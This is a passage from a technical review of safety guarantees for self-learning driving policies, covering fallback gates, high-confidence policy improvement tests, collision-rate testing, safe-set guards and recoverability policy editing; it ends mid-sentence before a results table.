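The road test took place on Tianjin University's campus among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. An unmanned ground vehicle trained on one route for 100,000 steps while a human operator stood ready to take over. It then completed that route and drove a second one it had not trained on. It yielded to a pedestrian, steered around an obstacle and got through a busy intersection. This test gives stronger evidence than the Tongji vehicle test about sensing and interaction with other road users, because all the other traffic in the Tongji test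 was virtual.

The paper doesn't report the number of test runs, crashes or takeovers, or whether the vehicle entered the self-learning stage on the road. If the vehicle learned only from the operator's corrections, the test didn't use the gate.

### What "guaranteed" improvement means

The Tsinghua group claims that a gated policy will not perform worse than its baseline, and the argument for this is sound. UBRL's networks estimate the return if the car takes one action now and the baseline drives from then on. If these estimates are correct and the gate accepts an action only when its estimated return is higher than that of the baseline's action, using the gate for one step and the baseline afterwards is at least as good as using the baseline throughout. Using the gate for a second step cannot lower the expected return either, and the same holds for every later step.

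This guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline fails in a third of left turns, a gated policy that fails in 30% of them still meets the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the average return from each state, so an individual drive can go worse than it would have under the baseline.

The claim that more training never reduces DCARL's performance is stronger than a claim that it performs at least as well as the baseline, and a comparison with the baseline alone cannot support it. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 67% of turns and the gated system has reached 95%. An update that lowers the system to 80% would be a serious decline but would still leave it above the baseline. To prevent this, the system would also have to compare the new policy with the previous one. Statistical tests on whole policies make that comparison, usually before the new policy takes over.

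C-HAC's formal guarantee has a more basic problem. Its theorem gives this lower bound on the return $J$ of the gated system:

$$J_{\text{gated}} \ge J_{\text{human}} - (1-\beta)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here β is a weighted measure of how often the fallback drives, σ_max is the largest allowed standard deviation, and δ is 0.15, so 1 − δ is the 85% threshold. But $\Phi^{-1}(0.15)$ is about −1.04, so subtracting the term that contains it increases the result. As written, the theorem implies a larger improvement when returns are more uncertain, which cannot be right.

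The error comes from the proof, which uses the condition for choosing the human-guided policy to bound what happens when the self-learning policy drives, and then treats an upper bound as a lower bound. If the term was meant as a permitted loss, the guarantee would be very weak, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the loss could be up to 147 times σ_max when the self-learning policy always drives.

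### When the networks share an error

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its networks differ. Suppose turning through a gap is worth 0.05 less than waiting, but all ten networks overestimate its value by 0.15 because no one in the training data ran the amber light. Each network also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the networks then value the turn at 0.10 more than waiting, and each has an 84% chance of voting for it. With a threshold of 0.7, ten networks approve the turn about 80% of the time. A hundred networks would approve it almost every time, because adding networks averages out their separate errors but leaves the shared one.

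UBRL's ten networks train on largely the same data, because each record has an 80% chance of entering each network's dataset. A rare event that the car has recorded once appears in about eight of the ten datasets, and an event it has never recorded appears in none. A standard bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size with replacement, omits any given record from about 37% of its samples, compared with 20% for UBRL. For a simple average, UBRL's sampling produces only about half the spread of a standard bootstrap. The networks' random starting weights add some disagreement, but how much depends on the training.

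Results from the left-turn experiment support this. Zhou and colleagues followed the ten estimates in three example situations. The variance between networks was 0.005 in a situation that training had covered 431 times and 0.017 in one it had never covered. The standard deviation was therefore only about 0.13 in the uncovered situation, compared with 0.07 in the covered one, on a scale where success is worth 1. The estimates were close to the truth in both situations, so the networks had generalised well, but their disagreement would also have been fairly small if they had all generalised wrongly in the same way.

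The minimum training count is therefore valuable because it can reject an unfamiliar action even when all ten networks agree. However, it counts how often the networks trained on an action in similar states, and they may train on the same record many times, so one lucky turn replayed 40 times counts as 40. It also treats states as similar if they fall within the same tenth of each variable's range. If positions range over 50 metres, two states can count as similar even though an oncoming car is almost five metres closer in one of them.

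Neither check helps if the inputs are wrong. If the sensors miss a cyclist, all ten networks evaluate an empty road, which is probably a familiar state. The baseline plans from the same sensor data, so switching to it doesn't help either.

### Switching in the middle of a manoeuvre

Zhou and colleagues show one drive in which control switched twice within about 0.6 seconds. The learned policy started through the junction. After 0.2 seconds, the gate detected that the policy's next action, accelerating, had no training data and that the networks' outputs for it differed from one another more than before. The baseline took over and braked almost to a standstill, which avoided a possible collision with another turning car. The learned policy then resumed control and completed the turn.

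UBRL addresses part of the danger of such switches. Each new path starts from the position, speed and acceleration of the previous one, so switching between the learned policy and the baseline does not jerk the car. The value estimates also assume that the baseline takes over at the next step. If starting a turn would leave the car stranded when the baseline brakes, a correct estimate already accounts for this.

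A drawback is that the gate undervalues manoeuvres that the car must commit to for several steps. Accelerating into a short gap may be safe if the car keeps going but dangerous if the baseline brakes halfway. UBRL's estimates are based on the second case, so the gate will tend to reject the manoeuvre even if the learned policy would complete it safely.

C-HAC makes the opposite assumption, that the self-learning policy will go on driving. Its second-stage value network estimates the return on that basis, although the gate may give control back to the human-guided policy a tenth of a second later. C-HAC can therefore let the self-learning policy start overtaking because that policy would finish the manoeuvre well, then hand the car to a policy that brakes beside the other vehicle.

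Even UBRL's estimates may be wrong where a switch matters most. The baseline seldom enters a tight gap by itself, so there is little data on how it behaves after taking over in the middle of one. The training count covers only the two actions available now, not the states they lead to. If confidence drops while the car is in the gap, the gate selects the baseline without checking that the baseline can get the car out.

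SAGE's expert keeps control for a short time after each takeover, which prevents rapid switching. A similar rule for the learned policy would let it finish a manoeuvre, but would also delay the fallback when the learned policy had made a mistake. It would be safer to check before the manoeuvre begins that the baseline could bring the car to safety from every point along it.

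## Statistical guarantees that a new policy is better than the old one

An update gate tests a candidate policy before that policy has any driving record. Letting the candidate drive on real roads would create a record, but it would also expose people to an unapproved policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead estimates the candidate's performance from data collected while the current policy was in use.

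Thomas and colleagues' method estimates the candidate policy's return and then computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true return exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound is above a set standard, such as the current policy's return. They define "safe" only in terms of return, calling an algorithm safe if it has at most a chosen probability δ of outputting a policy whose return is below the standard.

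### Judging a policy by another policy's drives

The estimate relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded drives that the candidate would be more likely to produce. Suppose the current policy changes lanes in 20% of cut-ins, with an average return of 0.9, and stays in its lane in the other 80%, with an average return of 0.5. The candidate would change lanes in 60% of cut-ins. Each recorded lane change then counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each of the other records counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. Over 100 recorded cut-ins, the weighted average is

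$$\frac{20\times 3\times 0.9 + 80\times 0.5\times 0.5}{100} = 0.74 .$$

This is the candidate's expected return, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5.

For a whole drive τ, the weight is a product with one ratio for every step:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{can}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{cur}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The probability of a drive depends on the starting state, on the policy's choice of action at each step, and on how the traffic responds. Only the choice of action differs between the two policies. Dividing the drive's probability under the candidate by its probability under the current policy therefore cancels everything about the traffic, and $w(\tau)$ equals $P_{\text{can}}(\tau)/P_{\text{cur}}(\tau)$. If $R(\tau)$ is the return, the expected weighted return over the current policy's drives is

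$$\sum_\tau P_{\text{cur}}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\text{can}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{cur}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_{\text{can}}(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

which is the candidate's expected return. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, and it doesn't require a model of how other drivers behave.

This derivation requires the current policy to sometimes take every action that the candidate might take, because a car that never changes lanes provides no lane changes to reweight. The developer must also know the probability of the car choosing each recorded action. A safety guard or fallback gate complicates this, because dividing by the learned policy's probability gives the wrong weight if a rule-based driver chose the action.

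### Why long drives defeat the estimate

At ten steps per second, the weight for a ten-second drive is the product of 100 probability ratios. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the current policy to take each recorded action, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and that single drive can dominate the estimate. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.00003.

Most drives contain a mixture of such steps, but the variance still grows exponentially. Suppose the current policy picks between two actions with equal probability and the candidate picks them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and the weight after $n$ steps has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1.01^n-1}$.

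| Length of drive | Median weight | Standard deviation of the weight | Drives needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 170 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 0.007 | 145 | 2.1 million |

On longer drives, nearly every record has a weight close to zero, and the average depends on a few very large weights that a small sample will probably miss. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the amount of data such methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task.

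Later estimators reduce the problem. *CoinDICE* (2020) computes confidence intervals without multiplying the ratios of individual steps. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance sampling with an approximate model of the return to lower the variance. In its test of safe policy improvement, plain importance sampling produced much smaller gains than the doubly robust estimator, mainly because it could not accept policies that differed much from the current one. A gate that uses plain importance sampling therefore tends to limit a self-evolving car to small policy changes.

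### Exact bounds and the bootstrap

The choice of confidence bound can matter as much as the estimate. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compared several bounds on a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. They used 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps each, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

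Hoeffding's inequality, a classical bound, depends on that largest possible value. It gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, which is valid but useless because the return cannot be negative. Thomas and colleagues devised a bound that first lowers every weighted return above a threshold, here about 100, to that threshold. This can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. It was 0.154, close enough to the estimate to be useful.

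Bounds of this kind hold for any distribution of returns, provided that the drives are independent, but they are conservative. The bootstrap needs less data because it uses the recorded sample in place of the true distribution. It draws thousands of new samples from the records, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. The usual version, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, also adjusts for skewed data.

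In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues tested exact and bootstrap bounds at 95% confidence on a skewed distribution with a known mean. The exact bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size, while the bootstrap bound was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. On the valley exercise, their method improved the policy from 900 recorded runs with the exact bound and from as few as 50 with the bootstrap. They call the bootstrap version only "semi-safe" because its error rate exceeds the chosen level on some distributions.

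Rare crashes produce such distributions. If a policy crashes in 1% of drives, a set of 26 test drives has a 77% chance of containing no crash. Every bootstrap sample drawn from a crash-free set is also crash-free, so the bound does not reflect the crash risk.

### Changing the policy only where there is data

A developer can also build this caution into training. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method by Laroche and colleagues, does this without importance weights. It counts how often each action occurs in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action. Training can shift the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best. The aim is a policy whose return, with high probability, is at most a small amount ζ below the baseline's.

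SPIBB uses reasoning similar to that of a fallback gate, but applies it once, during training. The guaranteed bound on loss grows linearly with the planning horizon rather than exponentially, which is an advantage on long drives.

The guarantee still requires a lot of data. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for how often every action must appear in every state before unrestricted training is safe. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.95, returns of at most 1, a permitted loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 8.2 million records of each move in each square. Experiments use much lower thresholds. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses three or seven records. At such low counts, the theorem's bound on the loss exceeds the whole range of returns, so the evidence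 for these policies comes from experiments.

Two papers try to make the approach more practical. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed by using known relationships between the probabilities in different states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps each update close to the current policy, which extends the theory to neural networks that learn online. Its algorithm matched or beat PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, where a failed update only lowers the game score.

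### The test in a driving planner

HCPI-RL, a driving planner by Hu and colleagues, includes a gate of the kind that Thomas and colleagues proposed. In each round, the current policy completes 39 simulated drives. PPO trains a candidate on 13 of them, and the other 26 serve as test data. The gate computes a weighted return for each test drive and uses 2,000 bootstrap samples to find the lower bound at 90% confidence. If the candidate passes, the algorithm discards the stored drives. Otherwise, it keeps them and adds another 39 from the current policy.

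The planner trained on the truck cut-in and on a second emergency, in which a vehicle 10 m ahead brakes at 8 m/s². It then continued to learn while driving on a congested three-lane motorway. The table compares the planner with ordinary PPO and with the rule-based driver. The success rate is the share of 100 test episodes that had no collision.

| Scenario | Gain in return over PPO | Success rate compared with PPO | Success rate compared with the rule-based driver |
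|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cuts in | 44.7% | +20 points | +73 points |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 108.2% | equal | +100 points |
| Motorway | 64.4% | +21 points | +10 points |

The trained HCPI-RL planner had no collisions in the emergencies, though 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%. The rule-based driver crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked, so it was a weak baseline in that scenario. On the motorway, HCPI-RL drove 19.2% faster than PPO and 30.7% faster than the rule-based driver, partly because it changed lanes much more often.

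The comparison with PPO is the better test of the gate. On the motorway, both planners could hand control to the same rule-based driver. PPO kept switching between its own policy and that driver because its performance fluctuated, while HCPI-RL used the rule-based driver early on and then relied on its own policy. The comparison may favour HCPI-RL, however, because its step counter includes only the training drives, so 400,000 counted steps correspond to 1.2 million steps of driving. If the published learning curves use that counter, HCPI-RL had driven three times as many steps as PPO at each point of comparison.

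Hu and colleagues also tried confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. At higher levels the gate accepted fewer updates and the return improved more steadily, but the planner needed more data to find a candidate that passed. They suggest that users adjust the level to balance learning speed against stability.

The way HCPI-RL scales returns could cause a serious problem. Thomas and colleagues scale returns from 0 to 1, so a candidate very unlike the current policy gets tiny weights and an estimate near 0, the worst possible score, and is rejected. HCPI-RL scales returns from −1 to 1, so 0 is a middling score. If the current policy averages −0.3, a candidate with near-zero weights on every test drive gets an estimate near 0 and passes, because the records contain almost no information about it. The scale also matters when the records lack rare drives with large weights. On a scale from 0 to 1,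 such drives can only raise the estimate, so missing them makes the gate too strict. If returns can be negative, a missing drive could be a heavily weighted crash, which would make the gate too lenient.

PPO's cap on policy changes makes this less likely, but may not prevent it. If the ratio at each step were either 1.2 or 0.8, the limits of that cap, the weights on 100-step drives would have a standard deviation of about 7. The average weight over 26 drives would then have a standard error of 1.4, more than half the range of returns. Scaling returns to between 0 and 1 would be an easy improvement.

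The gate also compares the candidate's lower bound with a point estimate of the current policy's return, as if that estimate were exact. Computing a bound on the difference between the two policies' returns would be sounder. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this and uses the baseline wherever the learned policy declines to choose. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, its method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

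### How errors add up over many updates

Hu and colleagues describe their result as monotonic improvement, meaning that each new policy performs better than the one before. A test with 90% confidence cannot guarantee this, even if it works perfectly. If each of ten accepted updates has an independent 10% chance of making the policy worse, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Some of those declines may be tiny, since a much worse candidate is less likely to pass.

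The 65% figure assumes that the rounds are independent. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's limit on the chance of a decline over $k$ rounds to the smaller of 1 and $k\delta$. Thomas added that nobody had shown the lower figure $1-(1-\delta)^k$ to hold, because the rounds share training data. For ten rounds at 10%, the proven limit is therefore 100%. Ten such tests still wrongly approve at most one candidate on average.

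The 10% error rate also applies to each test separately, so bad updates can make up much more than 10% of those accepted. Suppose training produces 100 candidates, of which 90 are worse than the current policy and ten are better. If the gate accepts 10% of the bad candidates and half of the good ones, nine of the 14 accepted updates are bad. A high share of bad updates is most likely late in training, when real improvements are hard to find.

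Reusing test data weakens the guarantee further. When HCPI-RL tests a second candidate after a rejection, half of the 52 test drives were already used in the first test. If it tests five candidates before accepting one, the chance of a wrong acceptance can be as high as 50%. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) gives a correction for choosing the best of $N$ candidates on the same data. It adds ln $N$ to a term in the bound, which is equivalent to dividing the permitted error by $N$.

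*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in robot testing. If a researcher runs more trials after an inconclusive comparison of two policies and repeats the test, the stated error rate is no longer valid. The paper's method, STEP, is designed to allow repeated looks at the data. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of this kind. STEP requires trials of both policies, so a driving developer would use it in a simulator or on a test track.

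Medical regulators face a similar question about diagnostic software that keeps learning. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes a fixed allowance for wrong approvals. Each test uses part of the allowance, and the developer gets that part back only after a set period. A driving developer who wanted at most a 10% chance of approving a worse policy over ten tests could run each test at 99% confidence. This takes about 3.3 times as many drives as 90% confidence for the same margin of error.

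These calculations assume that future traffic will resemble the recorded traffic, so a policy that passed on summer records has no statistical guarantee for its first winter. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier error budgets hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. It also found that existing methods for changing conditions gave limits too wide to be useful over realistic periods.

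### More return with more risk

A gate that tests only the return can approve a less safe policy, no matter how much data it uses. Suppose the current policy averages 100 points per drive before crash losses and crashes once in 1,000 drives, while a candidate averages 101 points and crashes once in 100. If each crash loses 20 points as a penalty and another 50 because the drive ends early, the average net returns are 99.93 and 100.3. The candidate does have the higher return, so the gate would approve it even though it crashes ten times as often.

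The HCPI-RL results show that return and risk can rise together. In the emergencies, the planner earned a higher return and had fewer collisions than the rule-based driver, but it had a higher risk penalty, which is meant to reflect shorter time gaps. (The printed formula lacks a minus sign and would penalise longer gaps, but this is probably a misprint.) Hu and colleagues explain that the learned policy is aggressive, while the rule-based driver is conservative and fails in these situations. An aggressive manoeuvre may well be the right way to avoid a truck, but the return doesn't show whether the policy keeps short gaps only when it has to.

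The individual reward components also did not improve monotonically. Early in training, the planner's comfort and risk scores worsened as it prioritized speed, before recovering later. A developer who stopped training during that decline would have had a policy with a higher return but a smaller safety margin than its predecessor.

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) show in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that a guarantee on a weighted sum of objectives does not protect the individual ones. Their version of SPIBB requires the new policy to perform at least about as well as the baseline on every objective, whatever weights the user assigns. They tested it on a grid world and on hospital records of sepsis treatment. Each additional objective requires little extra data, so separate guarantees are practical when all the objectives are equally easy to measure. Driving does not meet this condition because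 collisions are much harder to measure than speed.

### What a separate limit on collisions would cost

In principle, the gate needs only one more test, which scores each drive 1 if there was a collision and 0 otherwise, applies the same importance weights, and computes an upper bound on the candidate's collision rate. The candidate has to pass both tests. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the old policy's drives in a similar way to check with high confidence that the new policy's safety performance is no worse.

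Cutting off large values can only lower an average, so it is safe for a lower bound on the return but can make an upper bound on the collision rate too low. A developer can avoid this by putting a lower bound on the probability of a drive without a collision, but that bound has to be extremely precise. In the mild 55-to-45 example with 100-step drives, the noise in the weights alone means that a simple 95% bound needs about 4.6 million drives to come within 0.001 of the true probability. At ten seconds per drive, that is nearly 13,000 hours of driving for a precision of one collision in 1,000 drives.

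The records may also lack the most important events. A good current policy seldom crashes, so its records contain few examples of crashes, and any new types of crash the candidate causes probably involve actions that the current policy rarely takes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that recorded real-world driving is almost entirely uneventful, so an average score over it can hide poor performance in dangerous moments.

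Running the candidate in a simulator removes the need for importance weights, but crashes are still rare, so a test needs many drives. Suppose the current policy crashes once in 1,000 drives and the candidate once in 2,000. A test at 95% confidence with an 80% chance of detecting this improvement needs about 37,000 drives with each policy. If the candidate's crash rate is only 10% lower, the test needs about 1.2 million with each. Driving that far on real roads for every update would be impractical.

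If the two policies crash equally often, no amount of data is likely to show that the candidate is better. A practical gate therefore has to allow some tolerance, such as a slightly higher collision rate, and small losses can then accumulate over successive updates. Feng and colleagues call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. In one of their simulations, each update made a diagnostic program 2.5 percentage points worse at either detecting the disease or ruling it out, and 1.25 points better at the other. The two measures took turns getting worse, and the tolerance was five points. If a gate approves 20 such updates, both measures fall by 12.5 points, although each update is within the tolerance. This decline happened consistently when each update was compared only with the latest version, but requiring updates to pass against every previously approved version kept it under control.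 A driving developer could likewise compare each candidate's collision rate with the lowest that any earlier policy achieved.

Simulation can reduce the number of real drives needed for a given precision. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real drives with simulated copies of the same scenes. Where the two agree closely, a large number of additional simulated drives can reduce the random error in an estimate from a small number of real ones. For the nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. *X4Val* (2026) serves a similar purpose and uses a learned predictor of the result. Its driving tests measured how far a planned or driven path was from a reference path. Neither result shows that the method works for collisions. Pairing helps to estimate collisions only if the simulated car tends to crash in the same scenes as the real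 one.

The simulator's accuracy also needs testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a worked example with 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones. The simulated rate is 2.25%, about a third lower than the 3.4% on the road. The paper argues that a developer should establish statistically how far the simulator can be trusted before using its results in a safety claim. Near misses are common enough to make such a test feasible, but they are useful only if they predict crashes.

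Some recent work evaluates policies by their worst outcomes. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return in a chosen worst fraction of drives, such as the worst 1%. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) directs a limited testing budget to the states and actions that most affect this average, rather than the most common ones. It also identifies a case in which CVaR adds nothing. If every drive without a crash earns the maximum return and 0.1% of drives crash, the worst 1% consists of all the crashes plus many perfect drives, so its average carries the same information as the overall mean. To learn more, the developer would have to look at less than the worst 0.1% of drives, where data is even scarcer.

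*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses the scarcity of extreme outcomes with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extends it to extreme ones. Policies trained this way lost less money in simulated extreme markets. In driving, the curve would be fitted to small gaps and extended to collisions, which would be valid only if the two have the same causes. The causes can differ, since a car that never gets close to vehicles it detects can still hit a cyclist it doesn't detect.

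Galesloot and colleagues combine SPIBB with a direct limit on risk, because a policy that improves on its baseline can still be unsafe. From the recorded data, they calculate a range for the probability of every transition between states, with 90% confidence that the ranges contain the true values. Assuming the worst values in these ranges, they then forbid any action after which the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target would exceed a threshold. This restriction is called a shield. In a small maze with moving ghosts, the worst 1% of the shielded policies did better than the average policy trained without a shield.

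This method doesn't require a recorded crash for every dangerous action, but someone has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The experiments allowed a 1% chance of failure in the maze and 20% in the three other tests, and a road vehicle would need far lower thresholds. The shield applies its threshold in each state without counting the risk already taken, so many small permitted risks can add up to more than the threshold over a whole drive.

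## Guarantees from confining actions and updates to a safe set

A system can keep small risks from adding up over a drive by permitting none. One way to aim for this is to define a set of safe states and allow only actions that keep the car in it at every step. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, call a set forward invariant under a policy if every drive that starts in it stays in it. They contrast this with a limit on expected cost, which guarantees average behavior but not invariance.

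### Where a car can still stop

A car that has not collided with anything can still be outside any such set. Suppose it is travelling at 12 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², the emergency deceleration used in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018). It needs 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres to stop. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road 15 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 4.9 m/s even if it brakes immediately.

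With $d$ for the distance to the obstacle and $v$ for the speed, the safe states are those in which the margin

$$b = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

is zero or more. Full braking keeps the car in this set, because every metre it travels reduces both $d$ and $v^2/8$ by one metre and leaves $b$ unchanged.

A policy's feasible set is the set of states from which that policy stays safe at every later time. This set is always forward invariant, and it depends on the policy as well as the car. At 12 m/s, the feasible set of a policy that brakes at 4 m/s² begins 18 metres from the obstacle. For a policy that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² in the same car, it begins at 36 metres.

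### Guards that keep actions in the set

A safety guard built on such a set changes an action only if the car would otherwise leave the set. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the obstacle at 12 m/s and needs 18 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 2 metres. The guard lets the car hold that speed for a tenth of a second, which uses 1.2 metres of the margin. A second step would make the margin negative, so the guard brakes fully and the car stops 0.8 metres short of the obstacle. The Tongji guard does not check whether the car can still stop.

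Reachability analysis finds the safe set by working backwards from collisions. It marks the states in which every action leads to a collision at the next step, then the states in which every action leads to a marked state, and so on. The unmarked states form the largest safe set. The usual numerical method works on a grid, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts its practical limit at about six continuous variables. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has a trillion points, and the state in Hu and colleagues' cut-in example has 21 variables.

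A control barrier function avoids the grid. It is a function like $b$ that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the guard requires

$$b(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(s_t)$$

for some α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, the car may lose at most a fifth of its margin per step. From 20 metres away, it then has to brake at about 2.7 m/s² at once instead of coasting and then braking fully. This condition is cheap to check while driving, but it is hard to find a valid function for complicated traffic, and the function usually covers only part of the largest safe set.

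One kind of shield simulates the proposed action followed by a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. If the simulated car reaches a state known to be safe, the shield allows the action. If not, the car carries out the backup manoeuvre that the shield checked one step earlier. This method needs no stored map of the safe set, but it takes more computation during the drive.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar check on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner did not account for other road users. The guarantee therefore does not depend on how good the policy is, which is useful when the policy keeps changing.

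Oh and colleagues proved that a guard need not make the final policy worse. Their theorem assumes a perfect guard, which intervenes only when an action would take the car out of the largest safe set. Any learning algorithm then stays safe throughout training, and the best policy it can learn earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is because the guard never alters a safe action, so the best safe policy can still drive exactly as it would without the guard. No guarded policy can earn more than that, since every guarded policy is itself safe.

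In simulation, a wheeled robot learned to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. A guard based on a neural estimate of the safe set reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A guard that simulated a backup manoeuvre had no violations in five training runs per task, and the robot's return matched or exceeded that of the unguarded learner. That guard could use stopping as its safe outcome because the obstacles did not move, but stopping a car in a motorway lane is not safe.

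### The price of preparing for everything

The theorem does not cover guards whose safe set is smaller than necessary, as is usual in traffic, where a guard has to allow for what other drivers might do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses reachability to decide which objects could collide with the car. If it assumed that vehicles may accelerate or brake at their physical limits, around 10 m/s², it would flag nearly every object, because over the paper's five-second horizon a vehicle accelerating at that rate would travel 125 metres farther than at constant speed. The paper therefore assumes accelerations between −3 and 2 m/s², which makes the check usable but excludes emergency braking.

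In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car approached dense crossing traffic at 10 m/s. An overly cautious planner, which assumed the worst about every other vehicle, braked early and waited for the whole intersection to clear. The paper's planner learned narrower sets of possible actions from how the other vehicles were driving, and it avoided collisions without the long wait. But a driver who has been calm for ten seconds can still do something rash, which a set fitted to those ten seconds may not include.

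Some of the caution comes from the guard's design rather than from the traffic. In the tests of *DualShield* (2026), an unshielded planner collided in 10% of runs. An earlier shielded method had no collisions but drove more slowly and less smoothly. DualShield also had no collisions and completed every run, even though it allowed for the full range of actions the other vehicles might take. However, it needed more computing time than the methods it was compared with.

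### Editing a policy where it can still be rescued

*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) adds a learned correction to an existing driving policy and applies it only in states where the policy is heading toward danger and the car can still be brought back to safety.

Their method first finds the original policy's feasible set. Let $F(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ seems safe for good and 0 if it does not. At the start, $F$ is 1 for every state without a collision or road departure. The method then repeatedly applies the operator

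$$F_{\text{new}}(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ F(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state if the original policy drives. After one pass, $F$ is 0 for every state that leads to an accident in one step, and after 50 passes for every state that leads to one within 50 steps. The states that keep the value 1 forever are the feasible set.

The next step is to find the recoverable states, which are outside the feasible set but from which some sequence of actions leads safely back into it. For these, the method uses a second function $G$ and the operator

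$$G_{\text{new}}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is feasible}\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\ \beta\,\max_a G(s'_a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$s'_a$ is the next state after action $a$, and $\beta$ is slightly below 1. Each pass multiplies the largest error in $G$ by at most $\beta$, so repeated passes converge to a single answer. $G$ is $\beta^n$ if the fastest safe return takes $n$ steps, and 0 if there is no safe return. Choosing the action with the highest $G$ therefore brings the car back as quickly as possible.

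In the braking example, suppose the original policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s², although the car can brake at 4. At 12 m/s and 25 metres from the obstacle, the car is outside the policy's feasible set, which begins at 36 metres. If it brakes at 4 m/s² for 1.1 seconds, it slows to 7.5 m/s with 14 metres left. The original policy can stop in that distance, so the car has recovered. This takes 12 steps of a tenth of a second, and with β at 0.99, $G$ is 0.89. At 15 metres, no action lets the car recover, so $G$ is 0.

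The edited policy is

$$\pi_{\text{edited}}(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s),$$

where π is the frozen original policy, δ is the learned correction, or residual, and $g$ is a gate that is either 0 or 1. In the example, the gate opens at 25 metres, the residual adds 2 m/s² of braking, and the gate closes 1.1 seconds later. While it is closed, the car drives exactly as it did before the edit.

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable state. The policy therefore takes every chance to recover, but the proof does not show how often traffic will leave the car such a chance. The method also doesn't help in some states where a different policy could keep the car safe. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a car in some positions on a motorway ramp can stay safe indefinitely but cannot get back to the original policy's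 feasible set. The method leaves the original policy in control there, and the car eventually crashes.

### What the edit repaired

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy had a collision or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they retrained the whole policy with reinforcement learning on the same training data. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

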